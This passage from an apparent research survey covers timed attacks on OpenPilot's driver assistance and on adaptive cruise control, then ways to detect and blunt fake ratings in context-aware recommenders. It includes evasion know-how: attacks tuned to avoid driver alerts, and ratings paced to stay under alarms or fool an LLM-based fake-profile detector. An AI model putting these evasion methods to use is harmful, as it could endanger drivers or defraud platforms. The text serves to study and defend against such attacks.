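and the closing speed doubles to 10 m/s. If the gap was 100 m, 81 m remain and the car can slow down in time. If the gap was 30 m, only 11 m remain. Losing a closing speed of $v$ with braking $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, which is 14 m at 3.5 m/s², the strongest braking that OpenPilot's safety rules allow. An emergency brake that manages 8 m/s² needs about 6 m, so it has to start within half a second. But if the car ahead were travelling at 35 m/s, the gap would grow by 6 m despite the false command.

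Lane position matters in the same way. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s reaches a line 1 m away in two seconds and a line 0.2 m away in 0.4 seconds.

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, used this idea to test OpenPilot for faults. They listed the combinations of speed and distance in which accelerating or braking would be dangerous. For example, braking is right when the car is closing in on another but can cause a rear-end collision when the road ahead is clear. Faults introduced in these situations caused more kinds of hazard than faults introduced at random times. Gautham et al. (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, point out that road conditions also matter, since braking that would prevent a collision on a normal road may come too late on snow.

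### The 2022 OpenPilot simulations

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* turned this method into an attack and tested it on OpenPilot connected to a driving simulator. In each 50-second run, the car approached a slower one at 60 mph, and the attack made it accelerate, brake or steer wrongly. The study counted a hazard when the car followed too closely, left its lane, or stopped with no car ahead. A simulated driver stepped in 2.5 seconds after noticing an alert or an abnormal movement. The study ran the fully random attack 14,400 times and each of the other attacks 1,440 times.

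| Start | Duration | False values | Hazard | Accident | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | Fixed | 39.8% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Random | 2.5 s | Fixed | 53.5% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Context-aware | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | Fixed | 26.9% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| Context-aware | Context-aware | Fixed | 76.6% | 55.0% | 9.9% |
| Context-aware | Context-aware | Adjusted | 83.4% | 44.5% | 0.3% |

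With fixed values, matching both the start and the duration to the situation raised the hazard rate from 53.5% to 76.6%. Adjusting the values as well raised the rate by only seven more percentage points. It also reduced accidents, probably because the adjusted values had lower limits. Its clearest benefit to the attacker was cutting the number of runs with an alert from 142 to four, although 122 of the 142 came from one type of attack, steering to the left.

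The benefit of good timing is hard to isolate from these figures because the random attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds, while the context-aware attack could apparently last longer. When the context-aware attack used adjusted values to make the car accelerate, a hazard took five seconds on average to develop. Attacks in which only the start time depended on context caused fewer hazards than fully random attacks. This may be because they began as soon as the situation became critical, and short attacks then ended before the gap had closed. The study found that a false-acceleration attack had to start within a critical period and last at least 1.5 seconds to cause a hazard.

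When the attacks used fixed values, an alert driver prevented 200 of the 240 hazards from false acceleration and halved the number of accidents. But the driver's reactions also caused 160 new hazards, for example when the driver stopped the car in the middle of a lane. The driver prevented none of the hazards from attacks on steering alone. Those hazards developed in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, well before the driver could react.

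When the attack adjusted its values, the simulated driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs. This result depends heavily on what the simulated driver could notice. The study lists hard braking, sudden acceleration or steering, and excessive speed, and the attack kept its values below the thresholds for noticing them. The list doesn't include getting too close to the car ahead, which a real driver watching the road would probably notice.

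### False distances in adaptive cruise control

Zhou, Chen and colleagues separated the effect of timing from that of the false value more cleanly in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2025; preprint 2023). Their attack alters the camera image so that the car ahead seems farther away than it is. They ran each version 1,000 times in a simulator and counted collisions. With no driver or emergency braking to intervene, the full attack succeeded in every run. The same image changes succeeded in 3.5% of runs when made at random times for random durations of up to 2.5 seconds. Random image changes made with the original timing succeeded in 0.7% of runs.

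The attack therefore needed both good timing and an effective false value. The paper's headline figure, a success rate 142.9 times a baseline's, is for the image changes. The figure for timing, which includes both the start and the duration, is 28.6 times.

Random timing worked much better in the 2022 study, probably because that study included steering and counted more kinds of hazard. A false steering command can take a car out of its lane even on an empty road, but a false distance can cause a collision only if there is a car ahead. The 3.5% figure also depends on how much of each 50-second run the car spent close to the car ahead.

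Zhou and colleagues then added a simulated driver, limits on acceleration and braking, and automatic emergency braking. The full attack still succeeded in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking was switched off or used the same altered image. When emergency braking had its own camera, the rate fell to 48.7%. The attack with random image changes never succeeded, because the driver noticed the changes or the changes had too little effect. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the randomly timed attack with these safeguards, so it isn't clear how much timing matters when they are in place.

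The 82.6% success rate also depends on the assumption that the driver watches the camera image on a screen and intervenes if the average change exceeds 15%. The rate stayed the same for thresholds down to 1.5%, but fell to 20.4% at 1% and to zero at 0.5%.

### What later tests changed

The 2022 study left out emergency braking. When Zhou and colleagues tested the study's method of falsifying commands against adaptive cruise control, the attack caused a collision in 81.9% of runs without emergency braking and 20.3% with it. The attack changes the car's commands but not the camera image, so emergency braking can still detect the car ahead.

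*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of OpenPilot in a different simulator. Without safeguards, every attack caused an accident. Emergency braking prevented all accidents from false distances when it had an independent sensor, but only 19% when it relied on the same false data as OpenPilot. Braking with an independent sensor did better here than in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where an independent camera prevented about half the collisions. The attacks, speeds and braking rules all differed, so it is hard to say why. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their attack changed the car's movement so gradually that emergency braking started too late.

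Attacks on steering remained difficult to stop. The full set of safeguards prevented only 53% of the resulting accidents. A driver acting alone prevented 78% with a reaction time of one second and 40% with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds.

Adding safeguards didn't always prevent more accidents. When the attack falsified both distance and steering, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding independent emergency braking and limits on commands reduced this to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. This can't be the full explanation, because the driver and command limits without emergency braking prevented only 38%.

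These attacks began at a fixed distance or place on the road, so they provide no new evidence about timing. Even without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the car ahead stopped suddenly, which suggests that some of the simulated situations were very difficult.

Data from real roads raise doubts about the simulated driver's fixed delay of 2.5 seconds. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver assistance and studied 6,206 of them in detail. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, so real drivers may often not need an alert to intervene.

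Taking over didn't immediately make the situation safe, though. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on another when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. The recordings cover ordinary driving without attacks and include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how many would miss an attack.

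A test on a real car supports part of the simulated results. Zhou and colleagues built a full-size dummy car from plastic pipe and moved it with small robots. A Lexus running OpenPilot followed the dummy safely without the attack but hit it during the attack, even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. In separate tests, the researchers drove behind a real car and fed the altered images to a copy of OpenPilot's model that didn't control the Lexus. The copy overestimated the distance by 15 m on average. The false image can therefore work outside a simulator, but these tests don't establish how often the attack would succeed in traffic.

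Simulators can also misrepresent how a car moves. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) found that OpenPilot reacted much more aggressively in a software-only simulation than with a real vehicle connected to the simulator, and that the software-only tests revealed little about safety. The 2018 and 2022 studies and both 2025 studies share an author, Homa Alemzadeh of the University of Virginia, so they do not independently confirm one another.

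### How this differs from attacking a recommender

A false driving command can injure someone within seconds, and nobody can undo the crash. In a recommender system, a false rating usually has a small effect on each list, and the attacker profits when many people see the target item. The platform can later remove the fake accounts and retrain its model. Timing also matters in attacks on contextual bandits, but those attacks can fail in most rounds and still cause a loss.

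The laws of physics limit which false readings an attacker can pass off as real to a driver-assistance system. The distance to another car changes gradually, whereas a person's taste in food can appear to change from one click to the next. If a camera takes 20 pictures a second and the reported distance jumps by 30 m between consecutive pictures, the other car would have to be moving at 600 m/s relative to the camera.

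A gradual error is harder to catch than a sudden one. Many cars use a Kalman filter, which compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports a simulation in which small, sustained errors in the measured speed got past such a filter, and the actual gap to the car ahead shrank almost to zero.

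### Monitors that judge commands by the situation

OpenPilot already rejects commands outside fixed limits, but these limits are the same in all traffic. A command to accelerate by 2 m/s² is acceptable whether the car ahead is 100 m away or 30 m away. A state-based monitor would allow it in one case and block it in the other. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes such a monitor for an automatic insulin system. It estimates

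$$P(\text{hazard within the next } T \text{ steps} \mid \text{recent readings and commands})$$

and stops a dangerous command before it reaches the pump.

The monitor has to act before harm occurs because, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out, a physical system can't go back and try something else. The paper constructs monitors with a mathematical proof of safety, which applies only while the real system behaves as the model predicts. If the system deviates from the model, a backup controller takes over.

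Deciding which commands are dangerous also takes judgement. Rubaiyat and colleagues classify accelerating towards a slower car as hazardous even when that car is far away, while Zhou and colleagues do not. A monitor that followed the stricter rule would interfere with ordinary driving more often.

Chen and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts the right acceleration and steering from the car's state and takes control if OpenPilot's commands differ too much from its predictions for too long. Even with uncorrupted sensor data, the monitor prevented only 23% to 40% of accidents, depending on the attack. When the attack falsified distances, the monitor cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But accidents in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, because the monitor steered badly after taking over.

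Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, check whether the reported gap and speeds fit normal driving. Let $a$ be the car's acceleration, $s$ the gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $\Delta v$ the speed of the car ahead minus $v$. In their driving model, a sensible driver accelerates more when the gap is larger or the car ahead is faster, and less when already driving fast:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial \Delta v} > 0, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial v} < 0 .$$

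The monitor calculates these three quantities from the readings it receives. If one of them falls outside the range seen in simulations without attacks, a backup policy takes over and sets the car's speed.

Yang and colleagues tested six types of attack ten times each on a simulated ring road with six cars. The monitor detected every attack, and five of the six types within 0.1 seconds. The sixth type, which froze the speed reading, took 8.7 seconds on average to detect. In steady traffic, an old speed reading stays nearly correct, so this attack was hard to notice but did little harm. It could be more dangerous just before the car ahead brakes, but they didn't test this because they started the attacks at random times.

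The test measured how often and how quickly the monitor reacted to attacks, but these measures don't count false alarms. A monitor can miss fewer attacks by becoming stricter in dangerous conditions. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), for example, describes one that tightens its braking thresholds near schools or on black ice. But on ice, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard could cause a skid or a rear-end collision.

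## Detecting manipulation within a context

Suppose a restaurant averages 200 ratings a day, including four from one context slice, such as people near the station between 7 and 8 p.m. An attacker adds 15 fake ratings to that slice in one day. If people rate independently, the daily counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard deviation of the total is about 14, so 15 extra ratings look like a slightly busy day. The standard deviation for the slice is only 2, so the same 15 ratings put it 7.5 standard deviations above normal. Concentrating the fake ratings makes them easier to detect, but only if the platform monitors slices as well as totals.

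Monitoring many slices produces false alarms. If a slice averages four ratings a day, the chance of more than ten is

$$P(N > 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{10} \frac{e^{-4}\,4^k}{k!} \approx 0.0028 .$$

A platform that monitors 10,000 such slices would get about 28 false alarms a day. Setting the alarm at more than 14 ratings would reduce this to about one every five days and would still catch an attacker who adds 15 ratings at once.

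A patient attacker can stay below either threshold. Someone who adds two five-star ratings a day for 30 days has about an even chance of never setting off the more sensitive alarm. If the slice's 120 genuine ratings from that month average 3.5 stars, the 60 fake ones raise the average to 4.0. A monthly count would expose this attack, because 60 extra ratings are 5.5 standard deviations above the expected 120. The platform therefore needs to monitor both short and long periods, although each additional check adds false alarms.

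### Signs in a single profile

The oldest detectors look for unusual accounts. In their survey of poisoning attacks, Nguyen and colleagues list several measures that such detectors calculate from an account's ratings. One is the account's average disagreement with other users:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{n_u} \sum_{i} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{n_i} .$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of items the user has rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, and $\bar r_i$ is the average of that item's $n_i$ ratings. Dividing by $n_i$ gives more weight to items with few ratings, which are easier to manipulate. Other measures compare a profile's length with the average, or its ratings with those of the most similar users. Fake profiles are often unusually long and unusually similar to each other.

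An attacker can easily keep the disagreement score low. Suppose a fake account gives five stars to a restaurant with 2,000 ratings and an average of 3.5, and gives 19 other restaurants exactly their average rating. Its score is 1.5/2000/20, or about 0.00004. An honest user who differs by one star from the average on every restaurant, each with 100 ratings, scores 0.01, more than 250 times as much. Calculating the score within a slice where the first restaurant has only 40 ratings would make the fake account's score 50 times higher, but honest users' scores would rise too.

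Nguyen and colleagues report that measures of this kind don't separate fake profiles from real ones well, especially when a real user behaves unusually. Later detectors combine several measures in a classifier, which needs examples of known fakes, and platforms usually have few.

A recent test suggests that some older detectors don't work against newer attacks. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested PCA-VarSelect on the MovieLens-1M dataset. This detector compresses everyone's ratings into fewer dimensions, then looks for abnormal profiles. It found 53% of fake profiles filled with random films and 75% of those filled with popular films. It found none of the fakes from four newer attacks, and it wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of genuine users.

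### Bursts of ratings

Another type of detector uses the timing of an item's ratings. In *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) divide an item's history into windows that adapt to the pace of the ratings. Their method cuts the history at the longest gap between consecutive ratings, then repeats this on each part until the gaps within a part are of similar length or few ratings remain.

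Suppose the gaps between ratings are 20 hours, 30 hours, 3 minutes, 5 minutes, 4 minutes and 25 hours. Ignoring the rule about parts with few ratings, the method cuts at the 30-hour gap and then at the 25-hour gap. This leaves four ratings made within 12 minutes in their own window.

The method then compares the ratings in every pair of windows. A window is suspicious if, compared with the average, it differs from the others more often, has more ratings, and has shorter gaps. To find a promotion attack, the method flags ratings in the suspicious window that are at or above the window's mean.

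The comparison uses a modified version of the t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ. Yuan and colleagues divide the sum of a window's ratings by the number of different star values in the window instead of the number of ratings. A window of fifty five-star ratings therefore has a "mean" of 250. This makes large bursts stand out, but the test's 95% limits no longer have their usual meaning.

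Yuan and colleagues tested the method on the 1,152 films in MovieLens-100K with at least ten ratings, and added 10 to 50 fake ratings to the films they attacked. The method found 96.5% of the fakes in promotion attacks with ten fake ratings, and about 99% in larger ones. For demotion attacks, the figure rose from 90.5% with ten fakes to 97% with 50. The detection rate of an older method with fixed windows fell from 98% to 59% as demotion attacks grew, apparently because a large attack spread across several windows.

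These results depend on the assumption that fake ratings arrive quickly and over a small part of the item's lifetime. Yuan and colleagues state this assumption and simulated attacks that fit it, with gaps of no more than 1,000 seconds between fake ratings. They also chose a limit of 0.389 hours, or 1,400 seconds, for the difference between the longest and shortest gap in a window. An attacker who spread the ratings irregularly over several weeks would violate the assumption.

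An attack on Saturday evenings might also escape this method. Five fake ratings on each of four Saturdays would form four small bursts a week apart, probably in separate windows. The platform could run the method on Saturday-evening ratings alone, as if those evenings were consecutive. This would bring the bursts closer together, but many restaurants would have too few Saturday-evening ratings for a useful comparison.

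### Festivals, holidays and news

Genuine ratings also come in bursts. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the method wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine ratings for films with few ratings that arrived close together, compared with 1.5% for films with many ratings spread over a long time.

Suppose a festival doubles the expected number of ratings in a slice from four to eight. The chance of more than ten ratings then rises from 0.28% to 18%. If this happened in all 10,000 slices, the platform would get over 1,800 false alarms in a day.

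The platform can reduce false alarms by comparing each restaurant with similar ones on the same evening. A festival brings more customers to many restaurants, while an attack may add ratings to only one. An attacker can still make fake ratings harder to detect by adding them during the festival. If the expected number of ratings rises to 12, then 15 fake ratings raise the total by only 4.3 standard deviations instead of 7.5.

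News is harder to allow for because it can affect a single place. If a restaurant appears on television, its ratings may jump while its neighbours' ratings stay the same. The platform then needs other evidence of manipulation, such as the age of the accounts or whether their reported locations are plausible, because blocking the ratings automatically would penalize a restaurant that had simply become popular.

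He, Sepulveda and colleagues, in *Time Will Tell*, use time to judge whether a single action is plausible. Watching a Christmas film may not fit someone's usual taste, but it makes sense in December. Their model learns vectors $e_u$, $e_i$ and $e_t$ for the user, the item and the time, and one version calculates a reliability score:

$$r = \frac{1 + \cos(e_u + e_t,\; e_i + e_t)}{2} .$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For example, a thriller fan might be represented by $(1, 0)$, a Christmas film by $(0, 1)$, December by $(0, 1)$ and July by $(0, -0.5)$. The score is the cosine between the film vector and the sum of the user and month vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0.85 in December but only 0.28 in July. The recommender gives less weight to actions with low scores and ignores those below a threshold.

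Using time information improved the recommendations, though not always by much. On MovieLens-100K with 20% random false interactions added, 24.3% of top-ten recommendations matched users' later choices with time information and 20.0% without it. On data from the shopping site Tmall, the figures were 0.80% and 0.78%.

Random interactions are a weak test of security, because an attacker can choose a plausible time. The model also learns what is normal from data that may include the attack. If many fake accounts rate a restaurant on Friday evenings, the vector for Friday evening may move closer to the restaurant's vector, so later fake ratings at that time would look more reliable.

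### Accounts that act together

Group detectors look for coordination between accounts that may seem normal individually. A typical detector links accounts that rated the same items, perhaps at similar times, and looks for clusters with unusually strong links. If two people each rated 20 out of 3,700 films at random, they would have about 0.1 films in common on average, so an overlap of ten films would be striking. Real overlaps are larger than this random average because many people watch the same popular films.

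Li and colleagues also tested two group detectors, GAGE and DGA-MFCA, and the results varied widely. On MovieLens-1M, GAGE found all the fake accounts in one attack and none in three others, while wrongly flagging 19% to 28% of genuine users. DGA-MFCA found all the fake accounts filled with random films on MovieLens-1M, but none of the equivalent accounts on news or clothing data. Li and colleagues were comparing these detectors with their own, and the original developers might have got better results with different tuning.

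CBS, a 2015 method that traces how suspicious behaviour spreads through the data, gave more consistent results. It found 95% of the fake users in MovieLens-1M, 86% in the news data and 77% in the clothing data, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of genuine users in each dataset.

An attacker can weaken the links between its accounts by giving each one different items and a different schedule. The accounts in a promotion attack must still all rate the target item, but genuine users rate it too. In a slice with few genuine ratings, the shared target and context together might reveal more than either does alone.

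### Asking a language model whether a profile makes sense

Most of these detectors use item numbers and ratings but no information about what the items are. SemanticShield adds titles and descriptions. A profile that combines cartoons for toddlers with violent war films and obscure documentaries may look normal as a list of numbers but odd to someone who reads the titles.

To limit use of the language model, the detector first selects suspicious accounts by their behaviour. It selects an account if its history is very similar to another account's or contains a high proportion of unpopular items, and treats all other accounts as genuine. The language model then receives each selected account's items, along with guidance about how real users behave, and labels the account "Real" or "Fake" with an explanation.

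Li and colleagues first used a large general model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to detect fake accounts, then trained a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to do the same. The training rewarded correct labels and penalized labeling a fake account as real more heavily than labeling a real account as fake. The training data contained fake profiles from six attacks and an equal number of genuine profiles.

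| Data | Llama: fakes found | Llama: genuine users flagged | SemanticShield: fakes found | SemanticShield: genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 92.7% | 0.72% | 100% | 0.07% |
| MIND (news) | 86.1% | 0.97% | 99.4% | 0.24% |
| Amazon clothing | 91.6% | 2.29% | 99.7% | 0.51% |

The percentages in the table are averages over the six attack methods that Li and colleagues used for training, though with different data. SemanticShield also detected 96.7% to 100% of the fakes from two methods absent from its training.

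SemanticShield's detection rates for individual attacks are all multiples of 1/60, so each test probably included only 60 fake accounts, even though 1% of the 50,000 users in MIND would be 500. Finding all 60 is impressive, but a detector that misses a few per cent of fakes could plausibly do the same.

It is also unclear how much the detector reduced promotion of the target items, because Li and colleagues measured ordinary recommendation accuracy, which the attacks hardly changed. On MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio for films that users really chose was 34.7% without an attack, 34.3% with one and 34.5% after SemanticShield had removed the suspected fakes. A target item could gain a lot of exposure without changing this figure much.

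An attacker could try to evade both stages. An attacker who chooses mostly popular items and doesn't copy another account too closely may never reach the language model. To get past the language model, the attacker could use another one to choose a believable combination of items. The language model also doesn't check when items were rated, so a sensible list of restaurants would look just as sensible if the account had rated them all within one minute.

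*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tested whether people and language models could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones, and its title describes the fakes as indistinguishable to both. This doesn't contradict SemanticShield's result, because judging a list of purchases is a different task, but it is a reason not to rely on a review's wording to identify fakes.

*GuardAgent* is designed to adapt to new kinds of manipulated item text by learning from its mistakes. In training, it receives one genuine and one manipulated description and must pick the manipulated one. After a number of wrong answers, it compares the pairs and rewrites its detection rules, for example to stop treating ordinary marketing language as suspicious. Someone must supply the correct answers, and if those came from user reports, an attacker might be able to mislead the detector with false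 reports. Half of the descriptions used in training are also manipulated, while the great majority in a real catalogue may be genuine.

### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector finds 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. It flags 95 fake accounts and 198 genuine ones, so the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

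$$\frac{95}{95 + 198} \approx 32\% .$$

This is close to the performance of a real detector, CBS, which found about 57 of 60 fake accounts on MovieLens-1M and wrongly flagged about 96 genuine ones, so 37% of the accounts it flagged were fake.

SemanticShield does much better, but it would still flag many genuine accounts when fakes are rare. At its average rates on the clothing data, about 66% of flagged accounts would be fake if there were one fake account for every 100 genuine ones, and 16% if there were one for every 1,000. In the second case, a platform that automatically closed every flagged account would close about five genuine accounts for each fake.

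Looking for suspicious slices first can considerably reduce false alarms. Suppose one of the 10,000 slices contains 15 fake ratings, each from a different account, and the other 40,000 or so ratings that day are genuine. If the platform checks every account with the 95% detector, it flags about 14 fake accounts and 800 genuine ones. If it checks only the accounts in slices with more than ten ratings, it flags the same 14 fakes but only about six genuine accounts.

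This calculation assumes that busy slices contain ordinary users. During a festival, they may be full of visitors whose new accounts and unusual histories make them more likely to look fake. The detector would then make most of its mistakes in the slices it checks.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of these tests used attacks that don't adapt to the detector. Yuan and colleagues used simple templates, such as random or average ratings. SemanticShield's training attacks include one published in 2024, but the two attacks it wasn't trained on date from 2021 and 2022. None of the fake-account detectors described here was tested against an attack aimed at a specific time or place.

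Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 study of agent-planned group attacks is an exception on the first point, because its attack adjusts to signs of detection. In their simulations, five detectors found 57% to 92% of the fakes from three earlier attacks but only 26% to 35% of those from the new one. They designed the attack themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. The five detectors did not include SemanticShield.

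Zhang argues that tests should use attackers who imitate both the statistics of real users' behaviour and the kinds of items those users combine. This seems right, because an attacker who knows about a language-model check has a reason to make profiles more coherent. Li and colleagues have published their code, which lets other researchers verify the results but also lets attackers test their profiles in advance.

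Avoiding one detector can make an attack more visible to another. For example, Zhao and colleagues' attack on sequential recommenders includes varied items to link the target to many interests, but a language model might flag that variety as suspicious. Copying a real person's history instead produces a coherent profile, but the check for similar accounts may catch it.

A good test would give attackers access to the detector, let them adapt the attack to it, and measure how far the target item still rises. The detection rate alone can be misleading, because a detector may be useful even if attackers avoid it. In the opening example, the alarm doesn't reliably catch someone who adds two ratings a day, but it keeps them from safely adding 15 at once. This slows the attack and gives the platform more time to notice it.

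### Checking a platform's own figures

A platform's count of removed accounts or reviews doesn't reveal how much fake activity there is. The count can rise because attacks have become more common, because the detector has improved, or because it makes more mistakes. If a detector finds a share $d$ of fakes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of genuine accounts, and it flags a share $q$ of all accounts, the true share of fakes is

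$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f} .$$

Suppose a platform flags 3% of its accounts as fake, and its detector finds 95% of fakes. The true share of fake accounts depends on how often the detector wrongly flags genuine ones. It is about 2.1% if the detector flags 1% of genuine accounts, 1.1% if it flags 2%, and 0.1% if it flags 2.9%. An outsider who knows only the 3% figure can't tell which is right.

The reported 70% reduction in fraudulent listings on Google Maps is hard to interpret for a similar reason. An outsider can't tell from that figure alone whether the number of undetected listings also fell. Amap's statement that only verified reviews affect a restaurant's score is also hard to check without access to its ranking system.

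A platform could make its figures easier to check by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all accounts, including those its detector classifies as genuine. The reviewers would need evidence such as device records and payment histories, which the platform can't publish without exposing its users. Even with this evidence, they might not recognize the most carefully made fake accounts.

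Outsiders can sometimes measure manipulation. Elmas and colleagues could estimate the share of fake trends on Twitter because the company provided a sample of public posts and notices of deleted ones. To do the same for a delivery app, researchers would need to know when and where people placed their orders, and releasing those records could reveal where customers live.

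## Limiting what manipulated data can change

No detector catches every fake rating, so a platform also has to limit how much the missed ones can change a recommendation. The simplest method is pooling, which estimates a small slice partly from its own ratings and partly from a larger dataset.

Take the restaurant whose 40 genuine weekend-evening ratings average 3.5 stars. Twenty fake fives raise that average to 4.0. The platform can dampen the rise by adding 100 imaginary ratings, called pseudo-ratings, at the restaurant's overall mean of 3.5:

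$$\frac{60 \times 4.0 + 100 \times 3.5}{160} \approx 3.69 .$$

The attack now gains 0.19 stars instead of 0.5. But suppose that nobody attacks, and that the 40 genuine ratings average 4.0 because the restaurant really is better on weekend evenings. The same rule then gives

$$\frac{40 \times 4.0 + 100 \times 3.5}{140} \approx 3.64 .$$

The platform would rank the attacked restaurant slightly above the better one. Pooling keeps 38% of the false increase and 29% of the genuine one, because the fake ratings make the slice larger and a larger slice gets more weight.

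With pooling, the attacker needs 70 fake fives instead of 20 to bring the estimate up to 4.0. The increase overstates the protection, though, because pooling also pulls rival restaurants' estimates towards their own overall means, which may lower the score needed for a place in the top ten.

The standard statistical choice for the number of pseudo-ratings is the variance of individual ratings divided by the variance of the true slice averages around the overall mean. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star and slice averages have one of 0.1, the platform should add 100 pseudo-ratings. If slice averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, it should add only 4, and the attacked slice then gets 3.97. Pooling therefore protects best when context has little effect on ratings. A service whose customers want very different things at different times has the most reason to use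 context, but heavy pooling would hide the differences it wants to learn.

The platform also has to choose which broader average to pool with. The whole-weekend average is a better guide to weekend evenings than the whole-week average, but it is easier to manipulate. In the earlier example, the same 20 fakes raised the whole-weekend average to 3.64, and pooling with that average gives 3.77 instead of 3.69.

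### Training against small shifts

Models that share learned parameters between contexts already pool data to some extent. Adversarial training tries to make those parameters more robust by repeatedly looking for the small change to them that would do the most harm, then adjusting the model to perform well despite that change.

*Adversarial Tensor Factorization for Context-Aware Recommendation* (Chen and Li, 2019) applied this idea to a model that takes a user, an item and a tag as inputs. A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, here one for each input. Like the factorization machine, the model adds dot products for user and item, user and tag, and item and tag, but it gives each user, item and tag a separate vector, or embedding, for each pairing.

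Let $\Theta$ be all these vectors and $L$ the ordinary training error, which is high when the model ranks a tag the user didn't choose above one the user did. Chen and Li solve

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; L(\Theta) + \alpha L(\Theta + \Delta) .$$

The inner step finds the shift $\Delta$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the error most. The outer step changes the vectors to lower the error both with and without the shift, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the error with the shift. The two steps alternate until the vectors converge.

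In the first example, the ramen bar leads the café by 0.32 in the evening, and the context vector contributes $\langle v_c, v_i - v_j\rangle = 0.22$ of that, with $v_i - v_j = (0.4, -0.2)$. If only the context vector can move, the inner step finds the most harmful shift of length 0.1, which points directly against $v_i - v_j$. This shift reduces the lead by $0.1 \times 0.447 \approx 0.045$, to about 0.275. The outer step is then meant to widen the lead if the data show that the user prefers ramen in the evening.

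Chen and Li's conference poster reports that their model was more accurate than three tensor models without adversarial training, both on MovieLens and on data from the music site Last.fm. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of recommendations that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model finds. The poster reports no test with fake profiles or falsified context, so these results don't show that the model is secure against manipulation. The model also treats tags as context, which is unusual. It receives a user and an item and predicts which tags the user might attach, so the tags are its output and don't describe the user's situation. Chen and Li name time and location as factors to add later.

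### Why fake profiles can get past it

A model that resists small shifts in the vectors may still be vulnerable to fake profiles. A fake profile changes the training data, and training on the changed data can move a vector much farther than $\varepsilon$.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an item's vector is the average of its fans' vectors. Each genuine fan's vector is $(0, 1)$, and an attacker adds 20 fake fans with vectors at $(1, 0)$. If the item has 2,000 genuine fans, the fakes move its vector by 0.014. With 40 genuine fans they move it by 0.47, and with two by 1.29. A limit of 0.1 would cover the shift for the popular item but not for the other two. The vector of a rarely observed context is probably about as exposed as that of an obscure item.

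Timing is also a problem, because the inner step searches around vectors that the model has already learned from the poisoned data. If the fake data has caused the model to predict that weekend diners love a certain restaurant, adversarial training may make that false prediction more stable.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* that adversarial training should still help collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on many users' behaviour. They prove that, in a simplified system with one item, adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of rounds, with or without fake users. The proof assumes that users' vectors follow a bell curve with little spread, and that the shift stays below a limit that depends on each user's vector.

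At least part of the proven advantage of adversarial training in this comparison seems to come from faster learning rather than robustness. The theorem has no minimum size for the shift, and when the shift is close to zero, the adversarial objective is almost exactly $1 + \alpha$ times the ordinary one, so each round of training takes a larger step. Faster learning is probably not the whole explanation, because the bounds on the improvement get better with larger shifts, up to the limit.

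The experiments are more useful. Zhang and colleagues used check-ins from the location-sharing service Gowalla, business data from Yelp and news data from MIND. The attacks promoted items that had not appeared in any top-fifty list before. The table shows the percentage of a matrix factorization recommender's top-fifty lists that included the target item after the attack. PamaCF is Zhang and colleagues' improved version of adversarial training.

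| Data and attack | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random items | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, popular items | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DP Attack | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Rev Attack | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
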